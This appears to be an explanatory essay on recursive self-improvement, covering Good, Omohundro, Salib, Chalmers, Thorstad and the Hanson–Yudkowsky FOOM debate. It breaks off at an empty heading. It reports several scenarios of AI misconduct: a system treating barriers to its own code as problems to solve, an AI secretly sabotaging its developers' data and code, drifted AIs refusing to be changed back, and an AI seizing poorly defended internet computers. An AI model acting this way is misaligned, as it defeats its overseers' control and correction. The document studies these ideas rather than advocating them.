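# The self-improvement drive and recursive self-improvement: from I. J. Good to the FOOM debate

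## Good's argument and the motive to self-improve

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the result does the same. Such a process might produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known statement of the idea in 1965. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro added that AI systems with goals would tend to improve themselves even if nobody told them to. Later that year the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world in this way, a jump nicknamed FOOM. The philosopher David Chalmers recast Good's argument in 2010 as a set of explicit premises, and others have since tried to model and measure the feedback it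 depends on.

### The argument of 1965

Good was a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and served as Alan Turing's chief statistician. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) set out a theory of how the brain works, because he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one short paragraph and has the following steps.

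1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

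People who quote the paragraph often stop before the proviso in step 5. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat pointed this out in a book excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and noted that the paper's opening sentence is also left out. In that sentence, written during the Cold War, Good declared that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", since international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

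Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the failed forecast does not affect his argument, which concerns what would follow if such a machine existed.

Steps 1 to 3 are the strongest part of the argument. People use human design skill to build the first ultraintelligent machine. The machine has more of that skill than they do, so it should be able to improve on their design. This still assumes that better designs exist and that the builders were limited by skill rather than, say, a shortage of materials or the time that experiments take. Good also discussed cost, which affects how soon the machine would come. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had seen no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of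 ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps alone, because they concern only what the machine could do. An explosion also requires that the machine, or somebody in charge of it, uses that ability, and that the improvements continue. The idea of an intelligence explosion therefore raises three separate questions, which writers often conflate: whether a system can build a better system (ability), whether it would (motive), and whether each gain makes further gains of similar size possible or each step yields less than the one before (compounding).

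Even if every machine designs a better one, as in step 3, how far the improvement goes depends on whether the gains compound. Suppose a machine starts at a level of 1 and its first redesign adds one half. If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before it, the level approaches 2 but never reaches it. If every redesign instead adds 10 per cent of the current level, the level passes 2 after eight redesigns and 1,000 after 73.

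Good's 1965 paragraph also leaves out motive, which he had addressed in an earlier version of the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a machine of sufficient quality "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In this version, the machine designs a better one because people have set it that task. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted Good at length in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that this arrangement would last. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If Vinge was right, what happens depends on the machine's own goals, and the argument needs a reason to think those goals would favour self-improvement.

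### Omohundro's case for a drive

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) supplied a motive for self-improvement, arguing that goal-seeking systems of any design will have a drive to improve themselves. An earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), had taken self-improving systems as given and worked out how they would behave. In this literature, what a system "wants" is shorthand for which actions it selects and implies nothing about feelings.

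Omohundro explained the reasoning most clearly in a ten-minute talk he gave in March 2008 and posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system is built. His running example was a chess robot that compares possible actions by their effect on its chess. Once the robot is capable enough, those actions include changes to its own software and hardware. Such changes can have longer-lasting benefits than a good move in a single game, because a more efficient algorithm helps in every game afterward.

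Suppose the robot plays 100 games a day and wins 60, but could win 70 a day if it first stopped playing for ten days to rewrite its program. It loses 600 wins during the pause, and the better program makes up for them in 60 days. Any robot that expects to run for longer than that, and that values wins in the distant future as much as wins today, does better by making the change.

The same permanence makes a bad change very harmful, which gives the robot a reason to preserve its goals. It will make a change only if doing so raises the expected value of its present measure of success, not the measure it would have afterwards. A change that made it value draughts instead of chess would lead to a future with hardly any chess, so the robot would reject it, however good its later draughts would be. Omohundro inferred that a capable system will study itself closely before it alters anything, and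 will make its goals explicit so that later versions continue to serve them.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A system with an odd goal that refers to itself, such as maximising the time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, would do best by rewriting that function. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. And a system in conflict with others might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the system itself, and reveal that desire to its rivals, because a credible threat deters attack. He credited the last exception to Carl Shulman.

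He also expected self-improvement to make systems more like agents that maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles for ever, burning fuel and gaining nothing. Markets and natural selection eliminate only the irrational behaviours that a competitor is exploiting. A system that inspects its own design has reason to remove the others too, if the repair takes few enough resources.

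Omohundro's 2008 paper uses "drive" in a weaker sense than the word suggests, for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) keeps the same qualification. His conclusion is therefore about what to expect by default. Chalmers classes the things that can override such a default as motivational defeaters.

In the talk, however, Omohundro was pessimistic about counteracting this drive. He argued that a system denied access to its own code would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build a separate agent to run the improved computations. But this second example works only against an aversion limited to the system's own code. If the system's goals also count building such an agent as a bad outcome, it has no reason to build one. Writing an aversion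 without such gaps may be very hard, but that is an engineering difficulty and does not follow from the nature of goals.

The argument also assumes that the system has a stable goal. Preserving U makes sense for a system that consistently pursues some state of the world. A language model whose apparent aims shift with its instructions has no single U for judging a change to itself, so Omohundro's reasoning applies to it only to the extent that training or deployment gives it lasting aims.

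### The successor problem

Omohundro's two conclusions are compatible as long as the system can tell which changes would alter its goals. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, based an objection on the case where it can't in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepted the standard reasons for fearing advanced AI: high capability is compatible with almost any goal, most goals give a system reason to gather power and resources, and alignment, meaning getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, is hard. He pointed out that an AI about to build a better AI is in the same position as its human makers were. A web essay, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, makes the same point.

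Salib considered two ways the machine could copy its goal into its successor, and argued that both fail. If a paper-clip AI gives its successor a copy of its own objective, and that objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two become rivals for metal. Giving both systems a single objective with shared credit also fails, he argued, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in training comes to pursue something that merely correlated with reward. He cited an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

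Suppose, then, that the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal into clips and ended up valuing the bending. It trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers casting, which makes clips faster, and ends up valuing casting. It is better at the shared objective, but it is a disaster by the first AI's standards because it will divert metal from bending and may destroy the first AI to stop it from interfering. The first AI also can't copy its own values into the successor, because they are spread over billions of parameters that it can read no better than people can.

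An AI that retrains itself instead of building a separate machine still risks ending up with different goals. Salib, replying to critics on the Alignment Forum, argued that a system whose goals had drifted would want to keep the new ones and would refuse to change back. The economist Joshua Gans had reached a related result earlier, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his model, a paper-clip AI declines to switch on an AI that specializes in gathering power, because the specialist would keep everything it gathered. The model assumes, however, that an AI can improve only through such specialists.

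The strength of this reason depends on the stakes. Let V be what the AI expects to achieve, by its present goals, if it leaves itself alone, and S what a successor with the same goals would achieve. Let p be the chance that the successor does share those goals, and count the other outcome as zero. Building the successor then has the higher expected value whenever p is greater than V/S. If a faithful successor would achieve ten times as much, any chance above one in ten is enough. Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if the doubt about the successor is large compared with the potential gain, or if the AI is more cautious than a pure maximiser of expected value. An AI that expects its developers to shut it down soon has a small V, so even a successor that is unlikely to share its goals can be worth building.

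### Why the order of abilities matters

Salib argued that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on three capabilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. He worked through the six orders in which these could appear in an AI whose goals conflict with those of people.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
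|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves to the limit at once | High |
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Holds back until it solves alignment | Low |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Holds back until it solves both | Low |
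| Alignment, seeing the risk, self-improvement | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, seeing the risk | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |

The ratings are not entirely consistent. The two orders that end with self-improvement get opposite marks, although in both the AI already knows how to align a successor by the time it can build one. This matters little, because Salib thought that by far the most likely order was seeing the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment. To improve itself on purpose, an AI must be good at machine learning research and must also understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might act differently. That understanding is already enough to see the danger. Alignment should come last because aligned AIs are a rare kind of capable AI. He found the same ranking among people. Most can follow the argument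 for AI risk, a few can advance the field, and nobody has solved alignment. He added that if alignment were easy enough to come early, people would probably solve it soon themselves.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that an AI that sees a risk will act on it. Salib noted that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, could explain the danger that improved AIs pose to their originals, but a model that can explain an argument on request may not act on it. Salib acknowledged that humans are a counterexample, since they understand the risk and build more powerful AI anyway. He attributed this to an arms race, and suggested that AIs might avoid one because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. Ordinary weakness may matter as much as rivalry. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* describes drug addiction as a spiral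 of self-modifications, which some people enter through foolishness or error and never leave.

Other systems would not recognize the risk at all. Salib set aside narrow tools with no model of their own goals, arguing that a tool people use to improve AI is not improving itself in the relevant sense. That is a fair reading of Omohundro, whose argument is about agents with goals, but such a tool could contribute to an intelligence explosion just as well as an agent could.

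### Copies, hardware and human developers

Some improvements seem to leave an AI's goals unchanged. It could run more copies of itself, or move to faster chips, without any new training. Salib argued that a copy whose goal is "maximise the metal that I bend" is a competitor, and that large groups of agents often behave in ways that none of their members intended. He also argued that faster hardware might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and that a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities. These objections make such improvements less attractive but don't rule them out. An AI could make copies that delete themselves after each task, or rent computers that already exist. In his forum replies Salib conceded that some improvements carry less risk, though he said it is hard to be certain which. The concession matters because he also accepted, in a footnote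 to the paper, that millions of human-level instances working together could amount to a superintelligence. Those instances could also work on alignment, and so shorten the pause that he expected.

A machine doesn't need a motive to improve itself if its developers assign it the work. A company that wants a better model can instruct its present one to write the training code, run the experiments and check the results, and the model only needs to be disposed to do the work it is given. Good described this arrangement in 1959, and the international competition he came to fear in 1998 puts pressure on governments and companies. Omohundro's drive still matters for a different problem, in which a system improves itself against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

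Under these conditions, Salib's argument would slow the process only if the AI resisted its developers, a possibility he considered. Such an AI might corrupt a research team's data, plant bugs in the team's code or produce misleading results. The argument, which began with an AI that declines to act, would then depend on one that secretly sabotages its developers.

Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly the ability of an average person, "at least if the AIs have any say". Capabilities kept rising through 2026, and developers built new models with help from earlier ones. If today's systems meet his standard of matching an average person at every cognitive task, the forecast has so far been wrong; otherwise, it does not yet apply. His claim about motive is harder to judge because companies decided to build those models. Confirming it would require a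 system that could do the research, whose developers let it choose whether to do so, and that held back to protect its existing goals.

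## Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, laid out Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualified every line of the argument below with "absent defeaters".

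1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore exist within centuries.

Chalmers himself thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems could be one. The definition is deliberately narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents an intelligence explosion, the conclusion that there will be an explosion absent defeaters would be trivially true. A lack of ability is not a defeater, so the premises have to establish ability, while the phrase "absent defeaters" excludes obstacles of motive and circumstance.

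### From people to AI+

Chalmers gave two arguments that people can build AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a system that behaves this way counts as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Because Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, he could set aside the philosopher John Searle's objection that an emulated brain might have no mind, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

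Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and its appearance on Earth would still not surprise us, because only beings who have evolved it can ask how likely it was to evolve. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answered 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on brain emulation.

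The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, since people can improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

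So the method that best supports the possibility of AI does not lead directly to AI+. Chalmers answered that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help people find an extendible method. The gap matters less now than it did in 2010. In *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini count the progress of deep learning, a form of machine learning, as further support for the premise that there will be AI.

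### From AI+ to AI++

Good's own reasoning reappears in the last premise, as an induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, human or machine. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and call one system significantly more intelligent than another if it leads by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Chalmers then argued:

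1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.

The argument depends mostly on the step from AIₙ to AIₙ₊₁. Chalmers assumed that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could build. Since AIₙ is one of the things its creator could build, AIₙ can build a system more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and absent defeaters it will.

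This step rests on the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers saw three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

Chalmers illustrated diminishing returns with a 10 per cent gain that leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains level off at about 21 per cent above the start, and 18 of those 21 points come from the first three generations. At a steady 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

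The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, because every system has to surpass the one before it by at least δ. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether each system can create the next. If the gains do shrink below δ, some AIₙ will be unable to create an AIₙ₊₁.

Whether gains are proportionate also depends on the scale. If every generation gains 10 per cent on one measure, then on a logarithmic version of that measure every generation adds the same fixed amount, which is a falling percentage of a growing total. Chalmers recognised the problem and restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence. Bales and colleagues raised a deeper doubt about whether an amount of intelligence can be multiplied by a constant, as a proportionate increase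 requires. If people can only rank systems as more or less intelligent, the proportionality thesis is neither true nor false.

Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the greatest possible intelligence. He answered the worry about diminishing returns with the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average human would have designed nothing of importance, even though the difference in their design ability was, he suggested, relatively small. Designers also need not improve a system by small steps that might lead to a dead end, since they can identify a promising design some distance from the current one and move straight to it. The thesis need not hold for every system or for ever, only within one class of systems for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

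A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parallel argument. Suppose people train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and thought that limits on the brain's capacity might cause diminishing returns. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects this one has to explain why designing machines is different.

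### The speed explosion

A machine can also become faster without becoming more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985. Suppose that processing speed doubles with every two years of design work and AI systems do that work. After two years the systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

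Chalmers treated the two explosions as logically independent, but speed matters to his timetable. At two years per generation, 49 generations take 98 years, which fits "within decades" only on a generous reading. If each generation also works twice as fast as the one before, all 49 fit into four years, but the final one takes about a fifth of a microsecond, which is too short to build and test a new chip. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics would stop the process short of infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero.

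Chalmers also used speed as a fallback argument in case intelligence has a limit not far above the human level. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He wrote that such a being would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs.

### Replacing intelligence with G and H

The argument so far treats intelligence as a single quantity, which many people doubt. Abilities that go together in humans may not do so in machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument with two capacities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. H is a capacity that people care about and that increases with G, such as some kind of reasoning.

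G(x) is the amount of G that system x has, and G′(x) is the largest amount of G that x can give to a system it creates. The last two of the argument's three conditions apply to the series of systems that starts with people and in which each new system has more G than its creator.

- **G′(people) > G(people).** People can create a system with more G than they have.
- **If G(a) > G(b), then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).** A system with 10 per cent more G than another can create systems with at least 10 per cent more G than the other can.
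- **For every y there is an x such that, if G(a) > x, then H(a) > y.** A large enough increase in G brings any desired level of H.

Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), where AI₀ stands for people. AI₁ has δ times as much G as people, so it can create a system with at least δ times as much G as anything people can create, including AI₁. By repeating the step, Chalmers showed that AIₙ can have at least δⁿ times as much G as people. A hundredfold increase in G takes log_δ 100 generations, which gives the figure of 49 when δ is 1.1. H may lag far behind G. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, it takes 73 generations with the same δ.

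This version needs evidence about particular abilities rather than a general measure of intelligence. An explosion in programming ability matters to most people only if it brings something else, such as better science or more dangerous weapons, and Chalmers considered it an open question how strongly such abilities correlate. The link can be indirect, since better designers may be no happier than worse ones but might be better at creating happy systems, if they chose to.

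### What could prevent it

Chalmers summed up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". Each part has its own kind of obstacle.

| Part | Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-amplification: more G brings a greater ability to create G | Structural | Each gain leads to a smaller one |
| Correlation: G brings H with it | Correlation | Programming improves but science does not |
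| Manifestation: systems use the capacities they have | Manifestation | A war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build |

Omohundro's self-improvement drive is relevant only to manifestation, because it gives a reason to expect that an AI+ able to create a better system will do so. It doesn't support the proportionality thesis, because even if a system is driven to improve itself, each improvement can be smaller than the last.

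Chalmers thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious, and motivational defeaters the most likely of these. People might decide against building AI+, or governments might prevent it. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because its designers made it reluctant, or because it saw that a successor was not in its interests, a possibility Salib later developed. One reply is that a single AI+ would be enough if it greatly valued creating more intelligent systems. Chalmers accepted that this may be right if the willing system is the first AI+, but if others come before it, they may be able to control it. The reply is also stronger if reluctance is a quirk of particular designs, because a willing system will then probably appear early. If reluctance instead follows from reasoning that any capable system would accept, as Salib argued, a willing system might not appear for a long time.

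Human reluctance may be the weaker barrier. Bales and colleagues pointed to the military and commercial incentives to build more capable AI, and expected refusals to be local and temporary unless a global organisation could enforce a ban. When Chalmers raised the question at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to stop AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

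The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the commentators Chalmers replied to in 2012, predicted a stranger defeater. He argued that if superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they have probably arisen already and run many simulated worlds, and we are probably living in one. He suggested that our creators would destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers answered that they would probably leave most of their simulations to run unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, and that an unobserved simulation poses little danger to them. Prinz also thought that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might end civilisation first. Chalmers did not dispute this, because his conclusion applies only if there are no defeaters.

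### Will the growth last?

In the 2012 exchange, Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full intelligence explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad focused on it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He granted that machines might approach human intelligence but gave five reasons to doubt that rapid growth would continue for long after that.

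One objection is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. How much this counts against Chalmers depends on the growth rate he needs. In some models, intelligence heads towards infinity within months. A hundredfold rise over 50 years requires growth of a little under 10 per cent a year, which is fast for such a long period but much less extraordinary.

Thorstad also argued that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. He argued that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too. But chip makers kept up their regular doublings from 1971 to 2014 by devoting far more people and money to research, even as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad called that increase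 in effort unsustainable. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems themselves would supply the extra research, and the outcome would depend on whether their efforts grew faster than the difficulty.

Thorstad's next two reasons, bottlenecks and physical constraints, are harder to overcome with more research. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Mining materials and building chip factories take time, and the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits affect hardware most. An AI that improved the software on existing chips could avoid many of them, unless today's algorithms are already near the best achievable, as Thorstad suggested they might be.

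His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The game ratings are weak evidence because the rating scale is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten. The point about transistors is stronger, but the proportionality thesis is about the gains from greater intelligence, not from more computing power.

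Thorstad was most persuasive about the Turing example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. Using it also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. The example still fails if only design ability is compared, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and the gap between Turing and an average person was not small. These objections remove the main evidence for the proportionality thesis, but they do not show that it is false.

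Bales and colleagues agreed that the thesis needs more evidence but found it less outlandish than it may first seem. A 10 per cent gain in one system's intelligence might give human engineers an idea for improving a different system, one better at designing AI. The improvement might also take years of trial and error. Allowing for these possibilities makes the thesis easier to believe but puts the timetable in doubt, because 49 generations at five years each would take 245 years.

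## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Chalmers allowed decades for the rise from AI to AI+ and decades more to AI++. Two years earlier, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about a much faster rise, in which one AI project improves itself so quickly that it outgrows the rest of the world. They debated mainly in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

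Both men expected machine intelligence to matter enormously and thought it would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about FOOM, which combines a claim about speed with a claim about location. Yudkowsky thought that within weeks or hours an AI could become far more intelligent than anything else and produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He also thought this would happen inside a single project. Growth could be fast without being local if many companies and their AI systems improved one another and sped up together. Hanson expected something like this, and near the end of the debate he called locality "the real sticking point".

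A later blog post, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes the AI revolution Hanson had in mind as gradual, though it was gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's scenario. Hanson thought the world's growth rate might rise by two or three orders of magnitude over several years, so that an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double every two months or faster.

### Improving the improver

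Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing a process from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, which have hardly changed how natural selection works. Sexual reproduction is one of the rare innovations that did. People have likewise improved their tools and methods for thousands of years with much the same brains as the first farmers. Writing and science helped them think better, but the discoverer of Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, could not rewire a human brain to follow it.

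An AI that understood its own code could go further by improving itself. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI stores its own memories the old way, it can install the new method in itself and work on the next design problem with a better memory.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends that too. His total earnings after t years rise from 100,000t to 100,500t dollars, which is still linear growth. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four fifths of the interest, his holding grows by 4 per cent a year and reaches about $740,000 after 50 years, because the reinvested interest also earns interest.

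Yudkowsky expressed the change as the replacement of one equation by another:

y = F(t) becomes dy/dt = F(y)

In the first equation, the total y depends only on elapsed time, because something outside the process works at a constant rate. In the second, the growth rate of y depends on its current value. If F multiplies its input by a constant A, the first equation gives the straight line y = At and the second gives the exponential curve y = e^(At), leaving out constants of integration.

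This step is a change of model, not a deduction. A is dollars per year in the first equation and an interest rate in the second. The man's salary does not determine what interest rate he can get. Similarly, the pace at which people have improved AI does not determine how much an AI would gain from improving itself.

Yudkowsky's second example gives the step a firmer basis. In it, engineers who double chip speeds every eighteen months become software running on their own chips, which produces the same feedback as Solomonoff's speed explosion. If y is time as the engineers experience it, t is calendar time, and chip speed grows exponentially with y, then dy/dt = e^y, and y becomes infinite at a finite value of t. He called the scenario unrealistic and thought it left out the more important case, in which minds become better as well as faster.

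Yudkowsky also proposed testing whether feedback is strong by adding to the total and seeing how much the rate changes. He guessed that if Intel's human engineers received chips from ten years in the future, the doubling time might fall from eighteen months to seventeen. Engineers who were themselves software would work 64 times as fast on chips six doublings better. A reader objected that chip designers need powerful computers to simulate their designs. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not work at Intel, but he kept to his guess.

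### Level off or explode

Self-improving programs already existed in 2008, but they had not led to an intelligence explosion. An optimizing compiler, for example, translates a program into machine code that runs faster. Applied to its own source code, it might make itself 50 per cent faster, but the faster compiler uses the same optimizations as the old one, so a second pass yields no further improvement. Yudkowsky compared this one-time gain to buying a single bond.

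Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving system should either level off, because each improvement leads to too few others, or explode. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he argued that growth at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He compared that pace to the range of temperatures in which people can live, which seems normal to us although most of the universe is much hotter or much colder.

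Yudkowsky's evidence came from evolution. Under roughly constant selection pressure, our ancestors' brains improved at a steady or rising rate. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, so the rise to human intelligence did not need exponentially more hardware. Hanson replied that the small difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. This objection is fair, because even if returns did not diminish as evolution produced human intelligence, they might for a designer working above that level.

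The mathematics also allows growth between the two outcomes. If F(y) is the square root of y, then y grows as t²/4, which neither levels off nor explodes. So Yudkowsky's claim depends on the returns a real AI would get. A reader called Phil asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slow takeoff after saying that nobody could predict a takeoff's course quantitatively. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't know where an asteroid will go can still estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. This argument works if the possible growth rates are widely spread and nothing favours the human range. But as Phil pointed out, people do most of the work on an AI at the start and keep building its parts for some time, which ties its early growth to their pace.

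Some of the reasons *Hard Takeoff* gives for expecting rapid improvement do not depend on steady feedback. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the changes it has planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a great many. If 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement to its software also applies to all the new machines. He expected another jump when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook.

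### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with *Fund UberTool?*, a post about an imaginary company. UberTool has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson was doubtful because tools have always helped people to improve tools, and bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. In later posts he named the arrival of humans, farming and industry as the great transitions. Humans gained a vast lead over other animals, which could not copy what humans had learned, while farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads because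 their neighbours could copy them.

Hanson thought the nearest thing to a real UberTool was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs a few big insights as well as thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

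Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but gave a different reason. Engelbart's tools made it easier to cut and paste text, but people still had to do the hard work of finding a good argument with unimproved brains. If struggling with the typewriter is only a tenth as much of the work as Engelbart supposed, a hoped-for gain of 20 per cent becomes 2 per cent. Engelbart's team also depended on the outside world for most of its progress. If a group produces 1 per cent of the advances it uses and becomes 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only half a per cent.

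On this account, UberTool could work if the tool were itself a mind that could take over the work done by the outside world. The example therefore does not refute Yudkowsky, but under his explanation local growth depends on a condition that is hard to meet. An AI project that buys its chips and electricity from others can speed up only the part of the process it controls.

### Does recursion mean acceleration?

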